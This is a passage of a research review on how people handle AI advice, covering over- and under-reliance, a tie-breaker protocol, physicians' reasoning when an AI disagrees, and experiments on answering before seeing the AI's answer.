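They use signal detection theory, a standard method for analyzing uncertain judgments. Suppose that each AI answer seems plausible to some degree, and that a person accepts it if it seems plausible enough. Right answers seem more plausible on average, but some wrong ones seem more plausible than some right ones. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Reluctance, written c, is how far the person's cutoff lies above the midpoint between them:

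d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

When a person's answer differs from the AI's, H is the share of right AI answers that the person accepts, and F is the share of wrong ones. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(34%) is −0.41 and z(20%) is −0.84.

Berger and colleagues calculate both measures for each dataset. For the overall averages of 34% and 20%, d′ is 0.43 and c is 0.63. If people had accepted right and wrong answers equally often, d′ would be 0, so a value of 0.43 means they could tell the two apart a little. The positive c means they tended to reject both.

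The earlier example of a person who is right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time can show how much each problem costs. With independent errors, both are right in 56 of 100 cases. They disagree in 38, and the AI is right in 24 of those. If the person keeps every answer that the AI shares and responds to disagreements at the observed rates, their score is:

56 + (0.34 × 24) + (0.80 × 14) = 56 + 8.2 + 11.2 = 75.4

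This score is between the 70% they would get alone and the 80% they would get by always following the AI. The table shows how it would change if the person were less reluctant to switch to the AI's answer or better at telling when the AI is right.

| Discrimination | Reluctance | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | As observed | 34% | 20% | 75% |
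| As observed | None | 58% | 42% | 78% |
| As observed | Best possible cutoff | 93% | 85% | 80% |
| Twice as good | As observed | 42% | 15% | 78% |
| Twice as good | Best possible cutoff | 85% | 58% | 82% |

Given the observed ability to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, this person does best by accepting nearly all of its answers, which scores only 0.4 points more than copying the AI. So they do worse than the AI because they are reluctant to accept its answers, and even without that reluctance they couldn't do much better than it, because they are poor at telling when it is wrong.

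How people could have improved their accuracy differs between tasks. In the dataset on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so they would have gained a lot just by accepting more of its answers. In the dataset on book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and people had little general leaning towards their own answers or the AI's. They would have improved only by getting much better at telling when the AI was right.

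People may be reluctant to follow an AI's answer even when they know the AI is better. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment in which people could revise an answer only if the AI's was different. Concern about how they would look to others made people follow the AI 4.5 percentage points less often and lowered their performance by 2.7 points. They knew the AI was 85% accurate, yet they replaced its answers with their own, which were right only about 25% of the time. They spent no more time on these revisions than other participants did, so they probably hadn't examined the answers more carefully.

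The distinction also matters when testing a new design, because a design that reduces over-reliance may only have made people more reluctant to accept the AI's answers. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), for example, second opinions from human peers reduced over-reliance on an AI but increased under-reliance.

### Leaving disagreements to a second person

Berger and colleagues propose a way to use an AI without anyone having to judge its advice. In their *tie-breaker protocol*, which they call the hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI answer independently. If the two agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person answers without seeing the AI's answer, and the majority wins.

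If the second person in the example is also right 70% of the time, whether or not the AI is, the score is:

56 + (0.70 × 14) + (0.70 × 24) = 56 + 9.8 + 16.8 = 82.6

In the first 56 cases, the first person and the AI are both right, so no second person is needed. Only the first person is right in the next 14, and only the AI is right in the last 24. In both of these groups, the second person picks the correct answer 70% of the time. The protocol is therefore right 83% of the time, compared with 75% for ordinary advice and 80% for always following the AI.

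Across the ten datasets, the protocol was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, with gains ranging from 0.2 to 6.6 points. Berger and colleagues simulated the protocol by taking answers that people had given without AI help and trying every possible pairing of a first person with a tie-breaker. The tie-breakers therefore didn't know that their answers would settle a disagreement. In real use, a tie-breaker might take more care over a case they knew was disputed, and the first person might take less care because someone else would check the difficult cases.

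The protocol did better because tie-breakers sided with the AI more often. When the AI was right, tie-breakers agreed with it 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who had received its advice and disagreed. But when the AI was wrong, tie-breakers rejected its answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received advice. Cases that mislead an AI also tend to mislead people, so a tie-breaker is more likely to be wrong when the AI is wrong.

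This weakens the 83% estimate. With the tie-breakers' observed rates, the calculation becomes:

56 + (0.71 × 24) + (0.47 × 14) = 56 + 17.0 + 6.6 = 79.6

The protocol then does no better than following the AI every time, though it still beats ordinary advice by about 4 points. This estimate is also rough, because shared errors would change the number of disagreements too.

The same rates suggest that tie-breakers do better mainly because they have no earlier answer of their own to protect. Although they never see the AI's answer, d′ and c can be calculated from how often they agree with it. Their d′ is 0.48, hardly higher than the 0.43 for people who received advice, so they seem to be little better at telling when the AI is right. Their c, however, is −0.31 instead of 0.63.

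This kind of advantage depends on the AI being right more often than not. Compared with ordinary advice, accuracy under the protocol was 10.4 points higher when the AI was right and 11.9 points lower when it was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time across the datasets, so the gains outweighed the losses. If these differences stayed the same, the protocol would stop helping once the AI's accuracy fell to about 53%. That could be a problem for a hospital whose AI did well in testing but does badly on an unusual group of patients.

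The tie-breaker has to be reasonably good too. Berger and colleagues also compared the protocol with 16 versions of AI advice that included explanations or similar help, using another 50,390 decisions. The protocol was more accurate in 11 comparisons, about equal in 2 and less accurate in 3. The three in which it was less accurate all involved the hotel reviews, where people did little better than guessing. With people right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, the formula gives the protocol an accuracy of only 69%, because the tie-breaker rejects about half of the AI's right answers when the first person disagrees with them.

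Between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person, according to the paper's results section, though its discussion puts the lowest figure at 20%. In the example, 100 cases would require 138 human judgments. A strong tie-breaker helped everyone, but a weak one left people slightly worse off than ordinary advice would have, so an organization could reserve its best people for these disagreements. It should also compare the protocol with other uses of the same staff time, such as having two people discuss the difficult cases.

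### Doctors who changed the AI's plan

In the studies described so far, people could only accept or reject the AI's answer. Many real decisions have more options, and a person who sees an AI's answer may choose something that neither had first suggested. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues tested this with 228 American critical care physicians in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026). Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors treating it have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

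Each doctor read four to six descriptions of real patients with difficult cases and chose from 14 to 16 treatment plans. Five experts had rated every plan beforehand. Doctors received one of three kinds of AI advice, except on one randomly chosen case, which came with no advice. In the records of 6,928 patients, the AI's recommendations had looked better than the original doctors' decisions, but they were significantly worse in some types of complex cases. The experiment therefore tested how doctors would use advice that was often poor.

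| Advice | Doctors who chose a best-rated plan | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw one recommendation chose a best-rated plan 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for unaided doctors, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). They did far better than the 31.8% they would have reached by always following the recommendation, but that comparison is less useful because a doctor who ignored it completely would also have done better than 31.8%. Showing a single recommendation was significantly better only than showing the list of options to avoid.

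Sivaraman and colleagues think that some doctors did more than ignore the bad recommendations. The researchers arranged the plans on a grid by amount of fluid and vasopressors, and looked at plans one step away from the recommended one. When the advice was good, 48.7% of unaided doctors chose one of these neighboring plans, compared with 21.3% of doctors who saw the recommendation. When it was poor, 25.5% of unaided doctors chose one, compared with 38.8% of those who saw the recommendation. This rise was not significant on its own, but it differed significantly from the drop seen with good advice. With poor advice, the neighboring plans were also much more likely to be best-rated than plans further away.

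For example, for a 64-year-old woman with pneumonia and falling blood pressure, the share of doctors who added a vasopressor while avoiding fluids rose by 18 percentage points when they saw the recommendation. That plan was close to the recommended one.

Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation". They suggest that disagreeing with a recommendation led doctors to reconsider the patient and then move part of the way towards the recommendation. That would be useful deliberation prompted by disagreement, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, and they didn't record what each doctor would have chosen before seeing the advice. So we can't tell which doctors disagreed with the recommendation or which of them thought again.

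Simple compromise could also produce much of the pattern. Suppose every doctor moves one step towards the recommendation without judging whether it is any good. Doctors who started one step away would choose the recommended plan, and doctors who started two steps away would choose a plan next to it. When the advice was good, many unaided doctors were already one step away, so compromise would reduce the share choosing plans next to the recommended one. When the advice was poor, more started further away, so compromise would increase that share. The resulting plans would be good if the best treatment lay between the doctor's plan and the AI's, as it may have in several of the six cases.

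The doctors' own accounts offer only a little support for the idea that noticing a conflict made them think again. Of the 158 who wrote comments, 7 said that the AI made them think harder about the patient or re-evaluate the case, and 5 of these had seen a single recommendation. One of the seven said they had thought for longer because they felt watched and judged, which is a different reason from noticing a conflict. Under a separate theme, 12 doctors said the AI was useful as a prompt to reconsider their plan. Because the questions were open-ended, some doctors may have thought harder without mentioning it.

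After each case, doctors could also select ways the AI had influenced them. Those who saw a single recommendation were more likely to say that it made them second-guess their plan, but also that it gave them their initial plan. They were not significantly more likely to say that it made them re-assess the patient. Doctors who got their initial plan from the AI were not responding to a disagreement. Some doctors probably did reconsider, but the experiment can't show that this is why they made better choices.

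### A chatbot that always disagrees

A chatbot can question a person's reasons as well as offer a different answer. *Conversing with a disagreeing LLM improves people's inaccurate predictions* reports two experiments in which a total of 807 adults made 4,564 predictions about how likely various events were. They explained their reasoning to a chatbot that ran on a large language model (LLM). The chatbot responded either supportively or critically, and the participants then gave a final prediction.

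When people's first predictions were wrong, those who talked to the critical chatbot ended up more accurate than those who talked to the supportive one, mainly because they more often moved their predictions towards the outcome. Talking to the chatbot made people less accurate when their first predictions were accurate.

This is what we'd expect if criticism just makes people change their predictions, whether or not they were right. Suppose someone gives an event a 70% chance and lowers this to 55% after an argument. Their prediction is now more accurate if the event doesn't happen, but less accurate if it does. Criticism unrelated to the truth would therefore help people whose first prediction leaned the wrong way and harm those whose first prediction leaned the right way. The random assignment shows that the chatbot's criticism changed people's predictions compared with its support, but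 not that people became better at judging which predictions to change.

The benefit also has two possible explanations, because the critical chatbot was compared with a supportive one. The critical chatbot may have helped people find flaws in their reasoning, or the supportive one may have encouraged them to keep wrong predictions. Adding a group of people who explained their reasoning but got no reply would help distinguish these explanations.

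The researchers decided in advance whether the chatbot would agree, so its disagreement was not a sign that the person was wrong. Whether a chatbot like this improves accuracy overall depends on how often people start out wrong. If it led people to correct 20% of their wrong answers and abandon 10% of their right ones, for example, it would help overall only if more than a third of their initial answers were wrong. An AI that disagreed only when its own answer differed could do better, because its disagreement would be some evidence that the person was wrong.

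### Time and eye movements

Whether a person switches answers doesn't show whether they deliberated, so some researchers have recorded what people do between seeing the AI's answer and giving their final one. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had 283 people predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then chose again. The AI was right 73% of the time.

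People took about twice as long over the second choice when the AI disagreed with them. After accounting for other influences, a second choice that would take 10 seconds with a disagreeing AI took about 5.4 seconds with an agreeing one. Time spent reading the AI's explanations can't account for all of the delay, because disagreement slowed people to a similar degree whether or not they saw an explanation. When the AI agreed with them, people changed their answer in only 0.68% of cases.

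But people were not more accurate when they took longer. Their final answers were right 75.1% of the time when the second choice took under 2 seconds, and 66.8% when it took over 20. This doesn't mean that thinking made them worse, because quick second choices include more cases where the AI agreed, and an answer that both the person and the AI give is more likely to be right. To find out whether the extra time helped, researchers would have to compare fast and slow responses to disagreements of similar difficulty, or change how much time people had.

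Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction in one of the explanations to test whether people were reading closely, and 87% of those tested missed it. Everyone tested had chosen the right answer and the AI agreed with them, so they had little reason to read further. The test therefore doesn't show how carefully people read an explanation when the AI disagrees with them.

In an experiment reported in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people who took longer to respond after seeing an AI's recommendation were more likely to change their estimate, and changed it by more. The paper warns against treating the extra time as the cause, because people gave their estimates by moving a slider, and deciding how far to move it takes time.

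Eye movements can show whether people looked again at the case. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed 16 images of skin lesions with AI help. The dermatologists made more fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) when their diagnosis differed from the AI's than when it matched, whether or not the AI explained its answer.

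Chanda and colleagues interpret the extra fixations as a sign of greater mental effort. That is reasonable, but disagreement may not have caused the effort. Dermatologists also made more fixations on complex lesions, and a difficult lesion could lead them both to look more and to reach a diagnosis that differs from the AI's. They saw the AI's diagnosis before giving their own, so they counted as disagreeing only if they ended up rejecting it. Anyone who first disagreed, looked again and then accepted the AI's diagnosis would count as agreeing.

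Changing how much time people have gives better evidence about cause. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), people rejected wrong AI predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds for each decision and 67% of the time when they had 25. More time made people less likely to follow the AI's mistakes, and they probably used at least some of it to think. But this comparison covers only wrong predictions. If people with more time also rejected more right predictions, they may have become more reluctant to follow the AI without getting better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

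### What physicians say while they decide

Asking people to think aloud shows much more about their reasoning than timing them does. In *Augmenting medical diagnosis decisions?*, Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues (2021) asked 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians to talk through their reasoning as they diagnosed the lung disease COPD (chronic obstructive pulmonary disease) from scans and measurements. The researchers told the physicians that the AI was 90% accurate, but gave each of them one right and one wrong piece of advice.

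In the main experiment, with 47 novice physicians, 77% of diagnoses were right without advice, 90% with right advice and 55% with wrong advice. The researchers judged from what the physicians said that 36 of the 44 who noticed the wrong advice had been leaning towards the right diagnosis. Only 24 of the 44 gave that diagnosis in the end, so at least 12 of the 36 gave up a right answer. That rate, at least a third, is higher than the 20% in the ten datasets, perhaps because these physicians were novices who believed the AI was very accurate.

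When the AI disagreed, physicians responded in several ways:

| Response to disagreement | What the physician examined | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring or favoring the AI | Nothing further; they compared their trust in themselves with their trust in the AI | Kept their answer or switched |
| Self-justification | The evidence behind their own first answer | Often kept their answer |
| Supporting the AI | Evidence that might make the AI right | Switched |
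| Explaining the AI's answer away | Possible reasons for an error by the AI | Kept their answer |
| Active consideration | Their own reasoning and the AI's answer, checked against the evidence | Either, usually correctly |

One novice correctly concluded that a patient had COPD, then noticed that the AI disagreed. She wondered how accurate she and the AI each were, said she would normally ask an expert, and switched to the AI's wrong answer without looking at the evidence again. She did think about the disagreement, but to decide whom to trust rather than to work out what was wrong with the patient.

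Another physician saw signs of COPD, then saw the AI's answer, "no COPD". He looked at the scan again and decided that the patient had emphysema, a form of lung damage, instead. This let him accept the AI's answer while still recognizing that the patient was ill, but the diagnosis was wrong. He did think again, but he was rationalizing the AI's answer rather than his own.

A third physician dismissed the AI's advice by pointing to one measurement that might have misled it. The researchers had made sure that all the measurements pointed to the right diagnosis, so her explanation was wrong, although she was right to reject the advice. The same kind of reasoning would have led her to reject the advice even if it had been correct.

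A few physicians reconsidered more openly. One went through the scan again from top to bottom, considered signs that might support the AI's answer, and kept her original, correct diagnosis. Experienced radiologists more often re-examined the evidence when wrong advice conflicted with their judgment, but they also more often ignored correct advice.

These recordings are the clearest evidence that disagreement with an AI can lead to deliberation, because the physicians mention the disagreement and then return to the evidence. They are less useful for estimating how often this happens, because the samples were small, half of the advice was wrong, and being asked to think aloud may have made some physicians reason more than usual. The link between active consideration and accuracy is also uncertain, because the researchers identified the patterns from the same cases in which they observed the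 results.

Confidence ratings would be a poor substitute for these recordings. Jussupow and colleagues found that physicians who explained the AI's answer away rated their confidence in their decisions at 3.34 on average, almost the same as the 3.30 from those who actively considered both answers. Those who simply deferred to the AI averaged 1.81, so some people switched to an answer they had little confidence in.

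## Whether the person should answer before seeing the AI's answer

A person can disagree with an AI only if they have an answer of their own. Someone who sees the bat-and-ball problem together with an AI's answer of 10 cents may never work out the ball's price themselves, so they have nothing that conflicts with the AI's answer. In the three-stage model, a conflict between two answers starts deliberation, so this person has no prompt to think further. This is the main argument for the *answer-first order*, in which the person commits to an answer before seeing the AI's. In the *advice-first order*, the AI's answer is on the screen, or available on request, from the start.

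Answering first also keeps the person's answer independent of the AI's, whether or not disagreement makes anyone think again. The tie-breaker protocol depends on this independence, because a person's agreement with the AI is no evidence that the AI is right if they took their answer from it.

On the other hand, people who answer first may defend their answer. In the life-expectancy experiments, people defended even numbers that they wrongly believed were their own. Someone who has typed "10 cents" may treat the AI's correct answer of 5 cents as a challenge and look for reasons to reject it. People's reluctance to accept right AI answers in the ten datasets of Berger and colleagues is consistent with this, but those datasets don't compare people who answered first with people who saw the AI's answer first, so they can't show that answering first caused the reluctance.

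Public agencies usually show officials the AI's answer before they make their own judgement, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024). Its example is RisCanvi, which estimates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. An official sees the estimate and then confirms or modifies it. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only about two in ten of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. Officials seem to defer to the estimate, but this may be because they need a colleague to validate any change, rather than because they see the estimate first.

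### When the AI is available from the start

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments in which people could consult an AI while they solved seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. The experiments and a small online replication had 1,372 participants in total. Hidden instructions made the AI, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

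In the first experiment, people without the assistant got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People who had it got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong, a gain of 25 points and a loss of 14. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The assistant also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half its answers were wrong.

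In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, some people earned 20 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance in a lottery, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. The table shows the share of correct answers. The last two columns cover people who used the assistant at least twice. The "without AI" column comes from one puzzle that everyone had to solve alone.

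| Condition | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 47% | 80% | 20% |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds | 33% | 71% | 12% |
| Experiment 3, no payment or feedback | 42% | 77% | 27% |
| Experiment 3, payment and feedback | 64% | 85% | 41% |

Time pressure lowered accuracy everywhere, but hurried people who saw a right AI answer were still far more accurate than unhurried people working alone. Payment and feedback helped in every column. With them, people rejected 42% of wrong AI answers, up from 20%, and accepted 92% of right ones, up from 88%. People therefore became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and d′, the signal-detection measure of this ability, rose from about 0.3 to 1.2. They were probably checking some of the answers, because if they had only learned that the assistant was unreliable, they should have accepted fewer of its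 right answers too. Everyone in the group got both the money and the feedback, so we don't know which one mattered.

Shaw and Nave call the main pattern *cognitive surrender*, meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer without evaluating it. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which a person hands part of the work to a tool but keeps reasoning about the result. Across all the experiments, when people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they followed it 73% of the time, which the researchers count as surrender. In 20% of cases, they rejected the wrong answer and found the right one, which counts as offloading. In the remaining 7%, they rejected it but were still wrong. People who trusted AI more surrendered more often, and people who enjoy effortful thinking or scored higher on a short intelligence test surrendered less often.

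The definition is about how people think, but the measure records only what they answered. The assistant's wrong answers were the tempting ones, so someone who already thought "10 cents" and then read "10 cents" had no disagreement to ignore. The first experiment gives a rough idea of how common this was. People consulted the assistant on 53% of the puzzles where it was wrong and followed it on 80% of those, so they took its wrong answer on about 42% of these puzzles. But their accuracy was only 14 percentage points lower than that of people who had no assistant. So only about a third of the wrong answers that people took from the AI seem to have replaced a right answer they would have reached alone.

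That is still a large loss. But Shaw and Nave didn't record what people thought before they consulted the assistant, and no group had to answer first. Their experiments show that people rely heavily on an AI that is available from the start, but not whether committing to an answer first would have protected them.

### People who would have said "I don't know"

Some people know they don't have an answer, so the AI's answer has nothing to conflict with. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (July 2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer.

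In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without the AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. A replication found 44% and 3%. The result was similar when the AI's answer appeared automatically (35% and 1%). Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people got 27.5% of the questions right without the AI and 9.2% with it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

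If the AI had only given answers to people who had none, the number of correct answers would have stayed about the same. It fell, so some people must have given up a right answer or stopped looking for one they would have found. When people gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, they consulted the AI less and were right more often, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without the AI.

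Declining to answer less often would make sense if the AI were usually right, but Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test that. In the experiment that asked for a confidence rating after every question, people without the AI declined only 17% of the time. The researchers suspected that asking for ratings encouraged guessing, and dropped them from the next experiment, where people without the AI declined 32% of the time. Requiring people to answer before they see the AI's answer could also encourage guessing. They would then be comparing the AI's answer with a guess that doesn't deserve much weight.

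### An experiment in which answering first helped

The clearest result in favor of answering first comes from *Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026). The study gave 130 people in Britain the bat-and-ball problem and the Monty Hall problem, with five options each. In the Monty Hall problem, a player picks one of three doors, the host opens another door that he knows has no prize behind it, and the player may then switch. Switching wins two times in three, though most people think it makes no difference.

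One group had no AI. A second could open as many as three ready-made ChatGPT prompts for each puzzle, which always led to accurate responses. A third group first saw each puzzle without the prompts and could answer it, then saw it again with them.

| | People | Correct answers | Prompts opened per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 33% | – |
| AI available throughout | 41 | 49% | 0.63 |
| Answer first, before the AI | 39 | 38% | – |
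| Answer first, after the AI | (same people) | 67% | 1.33 |

Hussein Keke and colleagues explain the gain with the three-stage model. They propose that answering first helped people notice that their intuition differed from other answers, which led them to deliberate. They acknowledge that they didn't measure any of these steps directly.

The answer-first group may have done better simply because they asked the AI more often and it was always right. If we take 33% as the score people would have had without help, the group with AI throughout gained about 13 correct answers from 26 prompts, and the answer-first group gained about 26 from 52. Both groups gained about one correct answer for every two prompts they opened, so the answer-first group needn't have thought any harder about what the AI told them.

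Disagreement with the AI can't explain why participants opened the first prompt, because they hadn't yet seen any of its answers. Perhaps their first attempt left them unsure, which would fit the feeling-of-rightness account. Or perhaps they assumed that seeing the same puzzle again meant they should do something new, and the prompts were the only new thing on the screen. To measure the effect of disagreement, the experiment also needed a group that answered twice with no AI and a group that saw the AI's answer automatically after giving their own.

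The group with AI throughout is also an odd stand-in for the advice-first order. Its 41 members opened 26 prompts in total, so at least 15 never saw an AI answer. The experiment mostly compares people who used the AI with people who had access to it but didn't use it.

The first answer was optional, but this hardly matters because only one answer was skipped across both puzzles. The exclusions could matter more, because removing people for something they did during the experiment can make groups differ that were alike at the start. The researchers removed 3 people who failed an attention check and 17 whose reports were inconsistent, such as people who said they had used ChatGPT but had opened no prompts. Some of the 17 may have used ChatGPT in another window. If the three groups started with 50 people each, all 20 people removed came from the two groups with AI.

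The estimate is imprecise because each group had about 40 people and there were only two puzzles. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two AI groups runs from 2 to 34 points. Both puzzles are famous, so some participants may have seen them before.

### When the AI is sometimes wrong

Agudo and colleagues tested whether answering first protects people from an AI's mistakes, which requires an AI that is sometimes wrong. In their study, 150 people in Spain read witness statements and rated three defendants' likelihood of guilt as high, medium or low. The AI's assessment fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

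Everyone did two things in each case. They gave their own judgment with no AI assessment on the screen, and they confirmed or modified the AI's assessment. One group judged first and the other saw the AI first. In the case where the AI was wrong, the shares of correct verdicts were:

| | Own judgment | Confirming or modifying the AI's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Judged first | 66% | 43% |
| Saw the AI first | 37% | 34% |

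Most people (66%) read the evidence correctly when no AI had misled them. But their advantage mostly disappeared once they saw the AI's assessment, and the remaining gap between 43% and 34% was not statistically significant. Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 ended up with the AI's verdict, while 32 chose "medium". Some of those 32 were probably compromising between their own verdict and the AI's, although the witnesses clearly supported one side.

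A second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, with an AI that was wrong in three. The researchers dropped the ambiguous statements, so the right verdict was clearer. The result was the same. Judgments that people made before seeing a wrong assessment were closer to the evidence by 9 or 10 points on a 100-point scale. Once they had seen the assessment, 31% of those who had judged first got all three cases right, compared with 30% of those who saw the AI first.

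In the first experiment, seeing the AI's assessments first seemed to help people in the cases where the AI was right. Of those who had already seen the assessments, 63% judged both cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who hadn't. But the 35% reflects people's judgments before they saw the assessments, so it doesn't show how well they did in the end. In the second experiment, the difference was not significant.

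Agudo and colleagues still recommend that the person judge first, with the AI as a second opinion, but they add that a third party should settle any differences. Their data support using a third party better than they support having the person judge first. People made good judgments alone, but their judgments got worse when the same people had to reconcile them with the AI's.

### Forcing people to think

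Making people answer first is an older idea than chatbots. In medicine, *cognitive forcing functions* are steps that interrupt a quick decision, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient 75% of the time.

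Two designs showed the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. Three others tried to make people think. In one, people answered first and could then update their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. When the AI was wrong, people in these three designs found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw the suggestion immediately and 49% for people with no AI.

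Overall, though, the forcing designs scored 57% and the immediate ones 56%. Since a quarter of the questions had a wrong AI, we can work out roughly what happened on the rest:

| | AI wrong | AI right (calculated) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 40% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 72% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 67% | 57% |

So the forcing designs seem to have made people less likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, with little sign that they got better at telling when it was right. The figures also pool the three forcing designs. There were no significant differences among them, so the benefit can't be credited to answering first in particular, and a 30-second wait may have helped as much.

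Other experiments with the answer-first order have had conflicting results. Agudo and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people estimated how likely defendants were to miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Participants were most accurate when they made estimates both before and after seeing the algorithm's. In *Evaluating the Impact of Behavioral Nudges on Students' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a conference paper from Hanoi by Nguyen and Do, answering first appeared to make students less accurate. Vietnamese students answered a multiple-choice question about a reading passage, and the AI always recommended the same wrong option. Of the students who saw its answer immediately, 45% were right. Of those who answered first, 36% were right before they saw the AI's answer and 21% afterwards. In another group, which answered first with some AI guidance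 on how to approach the passage, the share who were right fell from 47% to 20% after they saw the AI's answer.

The evidence is too weak to conclude that answering first does harm. The study had 151 students in four groups, with 42 and 30 in the two groups that answered first, and it tested them on only one question. Students joined a group by clicking the top option in a shuffled list, which left the groups uneven. The group that saw the wrong answer immediately also did better than the 42-student group had done before seeing any AI answer. A wrong answer is unlikely to have helped, so chance or a difference between the groups probably explains part of the gap.

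The drop within each group is more convincing, because the same students answered before and after. In the two answer-first groups together, 29 students were right at first and 15 at the end, so at least 14 of the 29 gave up a right answer. Nguyen and Do found no significant change in confidence. These students had committed to an answer, met a disagreement and changed their minds, as the argument for answering first predicts, but they moved to the wrong answer. Some of this may be ordinary second-guessing, since no group answered twice without the AI.

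### Reading the evidence before the AI's summary

What a person has read before seeing the AI's answer may matter more than whether they have already given their own. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, September 2026), 278 people rated four products from Amazon. They rated each product after reading its description, again after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, and a third time after reading the other. The researchers made half of the summaries and half of the review sets negative, so the two often conflicted.

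The AI summary moved people's attitudes by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, but only about 0.4 when it came after. The reviews moved people by about the same amount whether they came first or second. When the two conflicted, people sided more with the reviews.

Everyone rated the product before seeing the AI summary, including people who saw the summary before the reviews, but the summary still changed their ratings. People who had already read the reviews changed their ratings much less, perhaps because they now had specific reasons for their opinion. They had also rated the product twice by then, so the extra commitment might explain some of the difference. Nobody can say whether changing less was better, because there is no right answer to how a person feels about a dog leash.

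If the reviews did make the difference, answering first would offer little protection to someone who has only glanced at the case, but might offer more to someone who has studied it. Not every result fits this, because the people who judged defendants had read all the statements first, and many of them still switched away from the right verdict when the AI was wrong.

### What answering first gains and costs

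Whether the answer-first order pays off depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose it raises accuracy by g points in cases where the AI is wrong and lowers it by l points in cases where the AI is right. If the AI's accuracy is a, answering first helps overall when:

g(1 − a) > l · a, or equivalently a < g / (g + l)

In the carbohydrate experiment, g is estimated at 19 and l at about 5, so the break-even accuracy is 79%. The forcing designs would gain about 5 points overall with an AI that is right 60% of the time, and lose about 4 with one that is right 95% of the time. The estimate of l is weak because it depends on a one-point overall difference between the designs. The true loss could be anywhere from close to zero to 12 points, and at 12 the break-even accuracy would fall to about 61%.

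Answering first doesn't always cause this loss. In the experiment by Hussein Keke and colleagues, people who answered first did 18 points better than those who didn't when the AI was always right. The likely reason is that they had to ask for the AI's help, and answering first made them ask more. Where the AI's answer appears on its own, people don't need encouragement to look at it, and the main effect of answering first may be to make them stick to their own answer. If so, answering first would suit a chatbot that people choose to consult better than a recommendation that always appears. No experiment described here has compared the two directly.

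People may also dislike having to answer first, though the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off in which the designs that reduced over-reliance most got the worst ratings. On five-point scales, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than those that showed the AI's answer immediately (2.95 against 2.64). But they found the task no harder, and the differences in how much they trusted the AI and wanted to use the system were not significant. The evidence for a trade-off is mainly that people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. Someone who trusts an AI will tend to follow its mistakes in any design, so these correlations don't show that forcing people to think made them dislike the system.

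The forcing designs may also help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, only people who said they enjoy effortful thinking did significantly better with these designs on the full task, which required finding the ingredient and choosing the best replacement. Their score rose from 2% to 11%, while other people's rose from 3% to 6%. On finding the ingredient alone, both groups gained by similar amounts.

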